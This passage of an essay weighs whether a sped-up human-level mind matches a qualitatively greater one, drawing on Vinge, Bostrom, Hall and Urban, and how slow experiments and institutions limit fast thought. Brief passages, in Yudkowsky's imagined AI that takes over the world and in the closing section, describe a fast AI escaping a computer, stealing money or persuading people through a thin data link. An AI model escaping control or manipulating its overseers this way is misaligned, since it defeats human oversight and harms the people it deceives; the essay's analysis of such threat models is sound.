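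Six weeks later, Bailey gave the Extropians list a reason to doubt that opinion. He imagined a superintelligence in a room in the year 1600, with all the physics of the day. It would probably reach general relativity before Einstein did in 1915, but people got there too, more slowly. If the machine explained the theory to Newton and his friends, they might call it nonsense or blasphemy, but eventually someone would "get it". Bailey couldn't think of any insight that people would never reach with enough time and coaching. He admitted that this proved little, because such an insight would be very hard for us to identify.

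In his reply, Bostrom granted that people could simulate any superintelligence step by step. He also offered a way to tell a lesser mind from an ignorant one. Psychologists distinguish *fluid intelligence*, which is closer to raw processing power, from *crystallised intelligence*, which depends on knowledge and conceptual tools. Bostrom wrote that a gifted Roman child who grew up today could do whatever we do, but that if one of us moved to an age of superintelligences, no amount of education would make that person their equal.

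This test of upbringing is the most useful addition to the analogy. Bailey had pointed out that a Roman philosopher might take modern people with laptops for superintelligences, so we can't conclude that a mind is better in kind just because it amazes those below it. Many dogs and apes have in effect taken Bostrom's test by growing up in human homes, and they did not become our equals. But nobody has raised a human child among greater minds, and Bostrom gave no evidence for his prediction of how that would turn out.

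In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) replaced the dog with a chimpanzee and left out the speed-up. Chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human, with our ambitions, philosophies and complicated societies. Similarly, he wrote, we may be unable to form a realistic intuitive idea of life as a "posthuman", a being with vastly greater capacities than ours. His reason was that biology limits the minds of all other animals, and he saw no grounds for thinking that it limits ours any less.

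Bostrom compared the limit he had in mind to our inability to picture a 200-dimensional sphere, or to read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall and understanding. We can't do these things because we lack the brainpower. He did not need to suppose that a computer could not simulate posthumans, or that no finite number of sentences in our language could express their concepts.

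Neither example is much like a dog's failure to understand relativity. Suppose that the library has 25 million books and that a reader finishes one a day. Reading them all would take about 68,000 years, or 25 days for an upload running a million times faster. The upload would also need a far better memory, but otherwise speed would be enough. Nobody can picture the sphere, but unlike a dog faced with relativity, we have another way to represent it, as the set of points with 200 coordinates that lie at a fixed distance from a centre. Anyone who can add up squares can check whether a point lies on it. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, made a similar observation about four-dimensional objects. We can't visualise them, but we find other ways to represent them and predict their properties, and this gets easier with practice.

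Bostrom suggested that our brains may also prevent us from discovering some philosophical and scientific truths. Perhaps philosophers have failed to agree on the big traditional questions because people are not smart enough to answer them. If so, the answers would be real examples of insights outside *R*(human). But the questions might be badly posed, or philosophers might just need more time, and Bostrom claimed only that his explanation was possible.

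In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had three categories instead of Vinge's two. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises them, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice. The words "in practice" make this a weaker claim than Vinge's, because a task that would take people a billion years is also impossible for them in practice.

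Bostrom again explained quality by comparing humans with other animals, but he also compared people who have some mental ability with people who lack it. The second comparison is helpful because it doesn't depend on a difference between species. If a person can lack one ability and be otherwise normal, there may be abilities that all humans lack without noticing. Grace proposed listing mental talents that humans could feasibly have but don't. Still, lacking an ability doesn't necessarily make any truth impossible to discover. A colour-blind physicist can't see the difference between red and green but can measure the wavelengths.

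Tim Urban, who writes the blog *Wait But Why*, gave the boldest version in the second part of a long essay on AI, which Huffman (2026), in *Quote of the Day*, dates to 27 January 2015. In a passage that appears in Toph's Notes' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Urban wrote that a chimpanzee can become familiar with humans and with skyscrapers but will never understand that humans built the skyscraper. To the chimpanzee, anything that huge is part of nature. Urban attributed this to "a small difference in intelligence quality".

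He then placed animals, people and future machines on a staircase. According to the extract in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), a machine just two steps above us would do things we could never understand, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us". A machine near the top would be to us as we are to ants, and could spend years trying to teach us the simplest part of what it knew and still fail.

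Vinge asked whether a dog would find an insight, whereas Urban says we could not even follow one. Urban also writes "will never" where Bostrom wrote "may". He was more cautious in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, where he said we "might not even be able to understand what it did". The staircase makes the idea easy to picture but adds no evidence for it. When Urban draws it, he assumes that the steps continue above us and that no one below can understand the ideas on the higher steps, which is what he needed to show.

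Yudkowsky has a better argument that minds greater than ours are possible. As Slate Star Codex presents it, mice and chimpanzees are immensely far apart in number of neurons, brain structure and the work evolution had to do, while Einstein is hardly any distance from the rest of us, though people tend to imagine the two gaps are about the same size. If such a small physical difference separates most people from the discoverer of relativity, a somewhat larger one might lead to discoveries that no human would make. But students can still learn Einstein's theory, so the argument supports a gap in discovering ideas much better than it supports Urban's gap in understanding them.

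### Hall's single threshold

Hall agrees with Vinge about dogs but not about humans. He explained why in "AIs: smarter or just faster?", the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*. The essay is undated but must be from early 2009, because the next part of the series comes just before a report on the previous week's AGI-09 conference in the institute's list of posts.

Hall begins with a pack of dogs that will never invent the theory of relativity, or even Newton's mechanics, however long they try. People who expect the future after the Singularity to be unknowable think we are like those dogs compared with future AIs. Hall thinks they confuse two meanings of intelligence. IQ stays fairly stable over a person's life, and the average IQ of scientists may have fallen a little since Galileo's day because there are so many more of them. Yet the scientific community now knows and can do vastly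 more. Hall expects self-improving AIs to progress as science does, by accumulating knowledge and better tools. On this view, IQ matters mainly if there is some minimum that a mind needs to take part at all.

He took the idea of a minimum from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. Von Neumann believed that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, so the process runs down. Once machines pass that level, they can build others more complex and capable than themselves, and the process "can become explosive". Turing described a similar threshold when he compared ideas with neutrons in an atomic pile. Hall applies the threshold to communities of thinkers, placing dogs below it and human science above it.

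A community could cross such a line even if none of its members could do so alone. Suppose, for example, that each idea a person hears leads them, on average, to half a new idea. Someone who starts with one idea and works alone soon runs out of new ones, because the tenth round of thinking produces only about a thousandth of an idea. But if everyone passes each idea on to three colleagues, who take it in different directions, each idea leads to one and a half new ones, and the tenth round produces about 58.

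Hall concludes that a self-improving AI would look a lot like the scientific community, but run faster. He argues that anyone who disagrees must believe in a kind of intelligence that humans could initially program and a computer could run, but that no arrangement of humans could simulate at any speed. He thinks this is impossible because scientists can imitate a Turing machine. He would happily call a robot hyperhuman if its brain consisted of 100,000 first-rate human minds running 100 times faster than ours. But he holds that those humans could, in principle, understand anything the robot could, given enough centuries.

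Hall writes that adding AIs to a graph of knowledge over time in a purely human future would give "exactly the same line" with different dates. If human science would know *K*(*t*) after *t* years, a scientific community sped up by a factor *k* would know *K*(*kt*). People took 315 years to get from the physics in Bailey's room to general relativity. At Hall's factor of 100, the same progress would take a little over three years, assuming experiments could keep up.

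Hall made one exception. If people learned how to build a mechanical system with common sense, they might use that knowledge to run companies and governments much better, even if they built no robots. This exception is larger than he seems to have thought, because better institutions would presumably also organise research better, which would change the line's shape as well as its dates.

Hall's 2007 paper develops the argument more fully, beginning with the case against his own view. Every other animal we know has a clear limit on the concepts it can form. Hall writes that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. Humans are animals too, and after learning quickly in childhood we settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world. We should therefore expect our minds to have a limit as well, and this is probably the best inductive argument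 for extending the dog's case to us.

He answered that humans are too different from other animals for this to be convincing. He calculated that about as many humans were born every eight hours as there were chimpanzees in the world, which was then about 100,000. Since we share nearly all our genes with chimpanzees, he inferred that our ancestors had crossed "some mental watershed". He saw a similar contrast with the Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10 per cent larger than ours but whose technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years. Hall warned that his information about Neanderthals was already out of date. Population and technology are also poor measures of understanding, and a small population may innovate slowly however clever its members are. But the comparison with chimpanzees gives us a reason not to assume that what limits them must limit us in the same way.

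### Learning without limit is not learning everything

Hall calls a learner *universal* if it can keep improving itself without limit. He ends the 2007 paper by claiming that if human intelligence is universal, people can in time understand anything that any other universal learner can. The corresponding claim holds for universal Turing machines, but Hall's definition does not guarantee it for learners. A program that lists the even numbers can keep producing new ones for ever without reaching three. Science could also grow for ever and still miss something that another kind of mind would see.

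Hall's own example of evolution makes the problem clearer. He suggests that evolution may also be a universal learner, because it keeps building on what it has already found. If so, life crossed von Neumann's threshold long before people existed. But life on Earth had no theory of relativity until evolution produced a creature that could think of one. So the growth of life passed at least one further turning point after it had become unlimited, and the growth of knowledge might do the same after us. Hall could reply that evolution did eventually reach relativity, through Einstein. But that is indirect reach, because evolution got there by producing a better thinker.

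Hall also argues that AIs will consist entirely of human ideas, and that we could trace everything they ever think of back to ourselves. But we can trace our own ancestry to animals much simpler than dogs, and that hasn't limited us to what those animals could understand.

In 2007, Hall conceded that the average human mind may be just below the level of universality, which fits poorly with the later essay. He thought that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and he compared this with the 1 per cent or so of people who become scientists or engineers. (The figures don't match well, since only about 0.4 per cent of people score above 140 on the usual scale.) He also noted that people generally believe Newton and Einstein saw things that others couldn't have seen, however long those others had spent. He suggested that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done,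 while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself faster and faster.

If that is right, the threshold falls within the human population rather than between humans and dogs, and most people are below it, as dogs are. Hall would then agree with Finney that an average person would never discover general relativity, even with unlimited time. He could still maintain that science as a whole has no ceiling, since it needs only a few people above the threshold.

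### Why the dog fits both accounts

Two simple models show why a dog's limits don't tell us whether humans have the same kind of limits. Suppose every idea has a level of difficulty and every mind has a level of ability. In the *ladder* model, a mind can reach only ideas up to its own level, so a higher mind can always reach ideas that a lower one can't. In the *threshold* model, this limit applies only to minds below a critical level, and a mind above that level can reach any idea given enough time. Suppose the dog is at level 2, the human at level 10 and the threshold at level 9. Both models imply that the dog will never reach an idea of level 10, but only the threshold model implies that the human can reach an idea of level 11.

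An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. The dog's failure is equally likely under both models, so it should not change how probable we think each is. Chimpanzees, crows and ants don't help either, because they are all below us. One failure cannot establish a rule for all minds, and a hundred failures from the same side of a possible threshold would be little better.

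Urban and Hall both use the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans, which also fits both models. Urban's staircase implies that another small difference would have an equally dramatic effect. Hall argues that such a small change could have such an enormous effect only by crossing a threshold. We would need to see the effect of the next small difference to know which of them is right.

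Human learning is better evidence, because humans are above Hall's supposed line. Hall admits that many people get stuck in mathematics, programming or economics, while a few polymaths, such as Leibniz and von Neumann, seem to have had no trouble with any field. If everyone could eventually learn any subject or idea with enough time and good teaching, that would favour the threshold model. If some people could never follow an idea that others find easy, a gap like the one between dogs and humans would already exist within our own species. Nobody knows which is true, because people who get stuck usually stop, and few have patient teachers for decades.

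If the gap between dogs and humans repeats between humans and greater minds, the most promising explanation is a difference in *inductive bias*, the tendency to favour some hypotheses over others before seeing much evidence. A learner needs such a bias to learn quickly, but a strong bias also narrows what it can learn, so every practical learner may be blind to something. Hall replies that individuals often have the wrong bias, but a whole community can try many biases until one fits some part of reality. This works well if human biases together cover everything there is to understand, but more scientists and more time would not help with a part of reality that requires a way of thinking no human brain would ever try.

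Size may matter as well. The human cortex has about 30 times as many neurons as a dog's, and Bostrom points out that a digital mind could have many more components than fit inside a skull. A machine with 30 times as many components as our cortex has neurons would have more than extra speed, since all of them could work on one problem together. Whether it would also have insights beyond us depends on whether extra size keeps producing new kinds of idea or did so only once, and we can't learn which by comparing dogs with humans.

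On the other side, Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, gave a good reason to think that the gap between dogs and humans won't recur between humans and greater minds. When people say that future minds will be to us as we are to dogs, he replies that dogs are not much good at understanding each other either, in the sense that we mean. A dog fails to understand us because it doesn't work out explanations, not because we are too far above it, and it would have the same trouble with a creature of its own level. Humans do work out explanations, and we apply the ability to dogs, to each other and to things that have no mind. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that people can explain anything that is explicable.

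Sullivan shows that the dog differs from us in something other than its distance from the mind above it, which is a serious objection to the staircase. But we may have only part of an ability that dogs lack completely. Hall compared human creativity to "the first peek of the sun over the horizon", and thought that even this much was very different from darkness. Someone who sides with Vinge can accept the comparison and expect greater minds to have more of the ability. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, isn't sure that anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to thinking faster. According to Overcoming Bias' *Hutter on Singularity*, he is sure that there is a lot of room for improvement overall.

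### Following an idea and finding it

Hall's side can best reply to Urban by pointing to ordinary education. Einstein needed years to find general relativity, and physics students now learn it in a university course. We also learn things that contradict our native intuitions. In Hall's example, people think of the ground as solid and of up and down as fixed, yet they come to accept that they live on a planet spinning through space. If a greater mind could break its ideas into steps as small as those in a good textbook, it is hard to see at which step every human would have to stop. Nim's teachers never got far enough with him to find out whether he could follow an explanation. The chimpanzee in front of the skyscraper is therefore a poor model for a person who can ask questions, take notes and come back the next day.

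Urban could answer that following every step does not guarantee understanding the whole. Somebody can check each line of a very long proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true. If a thousand people share out the lines, the group will have checked the proof, but no member will have seen all of it. Hall regards this as nothing new, since no individual understands all of today's science. But in most of science, at least one person understands each important idea. An idea that no single person could understand would be different. We have no clear example of one, though we might not recognise it if we did.

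A better defence of Vinge's argument is that it never depended on explanation, since nobody teaches the sped-up human. If a greater mind finds something that people could have followed but would never have found, it is still better than ours in more than speed. Bailey conflated following an insight with finding it when he wrote that people could reach any insight with enough "time and coaching". A speed-up provides the time, but the coaching has to come from someone who already has the insight.

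If Hall is right about Newton and Einstein, humans also differ from one another in which ideas they can find. Most people can learn at least the outline of what Newton and Einstein discovered, but would not have discovered it themselves in any number of years. If one human can exceed another in this way, it would be surprising if no possible mind could exceed Einstein in the same way. This supports a modest form of the analogy, in which greater minds would be to us as Einstein was to his students. It doesn't support the comparison with dogs, because a dog can't follow the idea even after someone else has found it.

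Even the modest form does not establish the fourth step of the argument, that no speed-up of a human mind would ever be enough. Suppose that a thinker has one chance in 10^20 per subjective year of finding a certain idea. Hall's robot, with 100,000 minds at a factor of 100, does ten million years of thinking in each calendar year, so it would need about ten trillion calendar years on average to find the idea. Those minds could then get there in enough centuries, as Hall says, but their speed would still be no substitute for a mind that finds the idea in an afternoon, which is Vinge's point.

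The answer also depends on whether we speed up one person or a civilisation. Vinge's weakly superhuman mind works alone, whereas Hall relies on a community whose members correct each other. Hall doubted that one individual would do as well, even without the usual limits on learning and lifespan, because that person might become too set in their ways to see past a mistaken theory. Wegener proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of geology, but somebody who had spent 900 years alone with one set of ideas would have nobody to challenge them in this way. So even Hall's account gives little reason to expect that a lone human upload could match every greater mind just by thinking for longer.

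## How far a slow outside world limits the value of fast thought

A mind that thought fast enough might get far more done than its rivals, even if it could never match some greater minds. Vinge's sped-up dog doesn't count against this, because the example concerns only what a mind could ever understand. A stronger objection is that thinking is only part of most work, and the rest takes just as long however fast the worker thinks.

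Vinge expected a fast human-equivalent mind to be formidable, and said so again in a September 1998 message to the Extropians list. He wrote that sped-up uploads would not become much greater within themselves, but "to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist". How impressive it looked would depend on how much of the work happened inside the mind.

### What the slow part of a job costs

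Computer engineers have a rule for this, which they call Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose that a share *p* of a task is thought, and that the remaining share, 1 − *p*, is everything else. If thought runs *k* times faster, it takes *p*/*k* of the original time, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole task then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

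A project might take 1,000 days, with 900 spent thinking and 100 spent waiting for deliveries, laboratory results and other people. Thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the 900 days to 0.9. The project still takes 100.9 days, so it runs only about ten times faster.

| Share of the task that is thought | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster | Thought 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
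| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 999 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The gain can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), so a mind that is already fast gains more from shortening the wait than from thinking even faster. In the example, a further thousandfold speed-up would save less than a day, while halving the wait would save 50 days.

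A slow world limits how soon a fast mind gets any particular result much more than it limits how many results it gets. The law assumes that the mind does nothing useful while it waits, but a mind with several projects could turn to the next one. In the 1,000 days that a person needs for one project, the fast mind could do the thinking for about 1,100, provided that enough laboratories and suppliers were free to do the rest. It would still wait 100 days for each result.

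A fast mind could also change the share *p* by choosing tasks that consist almost entirely of thought, or by reorganising a task so that it involves less waiting.

### Have faster processors meant faster progress?

The economist Robin Hanson raised a historical objection on the Extropians list in 1998. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with the processors involved, whether brains or computers. If progress means economic growth, Hanson argued, it had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster. He added that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the growth rate.

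Finney answered that many things affect progress, and that computers might still contribute too little to make a difference. He suggested comparing the computing power of all machines with that of all human brains. He thought our ability to solve problems might plausibly grow thousands or millions of times if machines had problem-solving methods as good as ours and exceeded our total computing power by a similar factor.

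Hanson's history is weaker evidence than it looks. The long acceleration before computers shows that farming, trade and growing populations can speed up progress without faster brains, but it doesn't show that faster brains would be useless. Amdahl's law can explain the disappointing effect of computers. If calculation made up 5 per cent of an economy's work, doing it instantly would raise output by only about 5 per cent. A sped-up mind would do all its thinking faster, not just the narrow kind that computers sped up.

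Finney also expected laboratories to produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead while others held back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that growth had long depended on how quickly they could absorb change. This is a better objection than his historical one, because having more ideas does not help people absorb change faster. But absorbing change also takes a good deal of thought, since people have to learn new methods, decide whether to trust them and negotiate over who pays. If everybody were sped up, they could do all of this faster, but a single fast mind would have to wait for everybody else.

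### A thousand years before dinner

Bostrom gave the best-known figures for fast minds in his 2014 book, which Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). An emulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If it ran a million times faster, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

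The arithmetic is about right. At 10,000 times normal speed, four hours amount to more than four and a half years of uninterrupted thought, long enough for a thesis that needs nothing from the outside world. But if a tenth of a four-year doctorate is spent waiting for experiments, the waiting alone still takes the fast student nearly five months.

Bostrom recognised that the outside world would seem slow to a fast mind. He imagined a friend dropping a teacup while your mind runs 10,000 times faster than normal. You would watch the cup fall for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A fall from one metre would actually seem to you to last about an hour and a quarter. If the shop delivered the new cup the next day, the wait would be about 27 years for you.

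A fast mind might partly cope with a slow outside world by being very small or by living in a virtual world, according to the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 5*. Small machines can move back and forth much faster than large ones, and a virtual world can run as fast as its computers allow. Neither would help with long distances. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth, which is 18 and a half hours for a mind running a million times faster than ours, so two such minds that far apart would have to communicate as if by post. A commenter in *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* describes a similar effect in electronic markets, where machines trade so quickly that those more than a few kilometres apart cannot usefully communicate.

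So it matters what else speeds up with the mind. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) argues that if the mind and its whole environment speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same and the inhabitants notice nothing unless they can see the outside world. If they can, they would see everything outside slow down, and the people there would look slower "but not dumber".

If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations in each subjective year. At a factor of 1,000, a daily newspaper arrives once every 2.7 subjective years. Hutter expects such a mind to become more reflective and make better decisions, but he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. If only the environment speeds up, decisions rest on more information but less thought. In his example, somebody held up by very slow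 colleagues would get more done if the colleagues worked faster.

Outsiders watching a sped-up society could at first record it and replay it in slow motion. But if the society ran 1,000 times faster than they did, one day's recording would take 2.7 years to watch at a pace they could follow. Hutter thinks they would eventually see only something like noise, partly because well-compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. They might then mistake the society for a greater kind of mind, even if its members were ordinary people having ordinary thoughts. Hutter concludes that an explosion in speed need not be an explosion in intelligence. He adds that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not faster, even if we can't say exactly why.

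### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Hutter's limit on information also limits science if the missing information can come only from slow experiments. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued this in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He rejected the idea that a smarter-than-human AI would solve the world's technical problems within days, which he attributed to "a confusion between intelligence and work". "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems.

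Kelly argued that nobody could find out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them. The answer requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, which are no faster than before. Kelly accepted that a super-AI would speed up science, and hoped it would do so significantly, but he denied that the results would be instant.

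Michael Anissimov, who wrote about the Singularity, replied in *Think Twice* (2013). He saw four ways to get through experiments sooner: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, or choose more useful ones. Drug researchers already had a robotic system that tested 1,536 compounds at a time. Physicists could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from a tower, and run thousands of trials in the time of one. Anissimov also pointed to the many inventions of the Second World War, including jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. He guessed that innovation was three or four times faster than in the years before the war, though experiments took as long as ever.

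These are good reasons to doubt that today's pace of experiments is the fastest possible. But running many experiments at once mostly takes equipment, which a fast thinker may not have. It also doesn't shorten any single experiment. If a researcher needs to know whether a treatment still works after five years, even a thousand simultaneous trials will take five years. Even the wartime example shows only a three- or fourfold gain, far below the speed-up factors Anissimov had in mind. He thought it absurd to suppose that a mind running ten million times faster than ours would have a negligible effect on science. He is surely right, but Kelly hadn't claimed the effect would be negligible.

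Anissimov's historical examples concern a different problem. He wrote that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet apparently nobody thought of it, and the first famous flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to show cells are only a few centuries old. If he is right about what the ancients could build, they lacked only the idea, but it is less clear that thinking faster would have supplied it. Millions of people had many centuries to think of the balloon, and for most of that time apparently nobody did, though perhaps hardly anyone was trying. Either way, the example is better evidence that thinking differently is valuable than that thinking faster is.

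### Steps that have to follow one another

In the section "Returns on Speed" of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that time is useful because it lets events happen one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had discovered electricity and passed on the knowledge. The twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a long series of discoveries that people could not have made all at once. Yudkowsky calls the length of such a chain its *serial causal depth*.

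One fast mind can be worth more than many ordinary ones when the steps of a problem must be done in order. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and each step needs a day of thought. One person needs 100 days, and so do a thousand people, because only one of them can work at a time. A mind running 1,000 times faster finishes in two hours and 24 minutes.

Yudkowsky compared how many steps humans and machines can complete in sequence. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, though billions of neurons may take part in each. If people had been talking for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, their conversation would be about 10^12 remarks long. A single computer processor of 2013 could perform about 10^14 operations in a day. As he admitted, a multiplication is much simpler than a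 remark, so the comparison measures the number of sequential steps, not the amount of thought in them.

He then asked how much of science is limited by the speed of thought. He put theoretical mathematics at one extreme, where progress depended only on how fast people could think, since computers seldom helped at the time. Particle physics and parts of astronomy were at the other. If astronomers thought twice as fast and nothing else changed, they would only be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He argued that most research is closer to mathematics than Kelly supposed. Nobody would leave a particle accelerator idle, but laboratories usually close overnight so that the researchers can sleep, so their instruments are not what limits their progress.

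This observation supports only a modest speed-up. A laboratory that is open for 40 of the week's 168 hours could use its instruments about four times as much. After that, researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would have to wait for the equipment, as the astronomers do. Some laboratories are also less idle at night than they look, because cells keep growing and samples keep drying after everyone has gone home.

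Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He argued that once thought is no longer the slow part, faster sensors and tools become worth building. People have had little reason to build very fast laboratory equipment, because slow humans would have to operate it. But he conceded that new equipment takes time to build, and that the wait could hold back even a very capable AI. He imagined one complaining that it had taken over the world in four days but had waited 20,000 subjective years for its custom-made proteins, which implies a speed-up of about 1.8 million times. Because the wait would be only days for us, he thought such delays might not add up to much as seen from outside.

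Yudkowsky also preferred to imagine a fast mind as a whole civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, and rejected the image of a lonely spirit trapped in a statue. The civilisation would extract everything it could from each piece of data and plan the quickest way to get better tools. This picture adds many minds as well as speed, so it suits an AI that can copy itself but not Vinge's single prisoner. Yudkowsky wrote in the same work that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences.

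Protein folding allows a partial check on this debate. In 2008 Kelly quoted, as an example of thinkism, a scenario in which an AI solves the problem within hours and then orders proteins by email to build nanotechnology. Since then, DeepMind's AI program AlphaFold 2 has learned to predict protein structures so well that *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a Nobel-calibre breakthrough. So computation could replace many slow experiments. But the program learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, which fits Kelly's view that the data have to come first. Yudkowsky had believed that if thought alone could predict protein structures, molecular nanotechnology was liable to follow very soon. It has not yet, though he had in mind a superintelligence, not human scientists with a specialised program.

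### Would a better mind have to wait as long?

Kelly directed his argument at smarter minds, but it would apply equally to faster ones if both needed the same experiments. But Anissimov suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. The table uses his figures and assumes that each experiment takes a day to run and requires a day of thought at ordinary speed.

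| Mind | Experiments | Days of waiting | Days of thought | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 times faster | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Better, at ordinary speed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Better and 1,000 times faster | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | about 10 |

On these figures, speed alone halves the time, while better choices cut it to a hundredth. But Anissimov gave no evidence that the better mind would need only ten experiments. If it still needed 500, it would take 1,000 days, as long as the fast one.

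A small puzzle shows that such large savings are possible but have a limit. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, and a test takes a day but can be run on a mixture of samples. Testing the samples one by one can take 999 days, and thinking faster will not help because this method requires almost no thought. Testing a mixture of half the samples, then half of the contaminated group, and so on, takes ten days.

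With ten sets of equipment, one day is enough. A tester labels the samples 0 to 999 as ten-digit binary numbers and makes one mixture for each digit position, adding a little of every sample whose number has a 1 in that position. The next day, the ten results give the binary digits of the contaminated sample's number. Even the best mind would need at least ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 cases, and it would still have to wait a day for the results.

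Waiting for experiments limits a better mind too, but usually less, because it can waste fewer of them. The puzzle shows that speed can also help avoid wasted experiments. An ordinary mathematician might need an hour to think of the ten mixtures. Sped up 1,000 times, the same mathematician would need 3.6 seconds and could start the tests almost at once. A fast mind can spend years of its own time designing each experiment, and will avoid as many unnecessary ones as its abilities allow. It falls behind the better mind only where the better design is outside its direct reach or too hard to find even with the extra time. Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity matters in practice in those cases.

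### Bottlenecks in 2025 and 2026

Today's AI systems offer some evidence about what happens when one part of intellectual work suddenly gets faster. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that we should think of AI like electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually. In slides on the same theme, Narayanan puts separate speed limits on inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them. Self-driving cars took decades because the systems had to learn on real roads. Ajeya Cotra, who discussed the idea with him in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, points out that such testing causes delays both because developers have to wait for the data and because people may not want to take part while the system still makes mistakes.

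Narayanan also uses the electrification of factories as an analogy. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, left everything else as it was and gained little. The large gains came after they rearranged the factory around many small motors. In terms of Amdahl's law, they had sped up one part of the work and then found that they needed to change the rest.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than progress in AI does. But they call for serious reforms rather than accepting slow institutions as fixed. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, explains their position with the example of medicine. AI may find drugs sooner while clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is whether we can redesign the trials. Trials take years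 partly because diseases take time to develop, which reform can't change, and partly because of forms, approvals and recruitment, which people could speed up if they wanted to.

The study by Codreanu and colleagues gives the most direct evidence about science. It includes a survey of 637 researchers in Britain and the United States, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time into more research. In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours would allow about a fifth more of the same work. But Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They also wanted better ways to check what AI produces. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. In an interview with Gamble, Codreanu said the kinds of task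 that AI may not yet be very good at were still holding back discovery.

We would expect this from Amdahl's law, though the survey relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they save. A growing backlog can also be useful, because a laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a year is better off choosing them from a hundred than from twelve, if somebody chooses carefully.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar unevenness in what scientists ask AI to do. They analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, and after about a third of requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for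 researchers, so they were probably more hopeful than most, but their optimism doesn't contradict the evidence of bottlenecks, because research can speed up a good deal and still move far more slowly than a machine thinks.

These studies describe people who use AI and do much of the remaining work at human speed, not a fast mind working by itself. They are better evidence about how quickly society will benefit from fast thought than about what a fast mind could do against someone's wishes.

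### Where speed decides the outcome

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI systems' power lie outside the systems, and that they should. Some are physical. A fast mind can't make wheat ripen sooner or get results from a collider that nobody has built. People impose others, such as a rule that a committee must approve a drug. A fast mind that wanted to cure a disease openly would have to wait for the committee, but one that wanted to steal money or escape from a computer wouldn't ask for approval.

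Speed makes the largest difference where nearly every step takes place in the mind or in machines that are just as fast. This is mostly true of proving theorems, writing software, planning and trading on an electronic market. Speed also helps Vinge's prisoner, which has only a thin data link, because persuading somebody takes few words and it can think about each for as long as it likes. Thinking 1,000 times faster may save months, but not years, in testing a vaccine or building a power station, because many of the steps are physical and slow.

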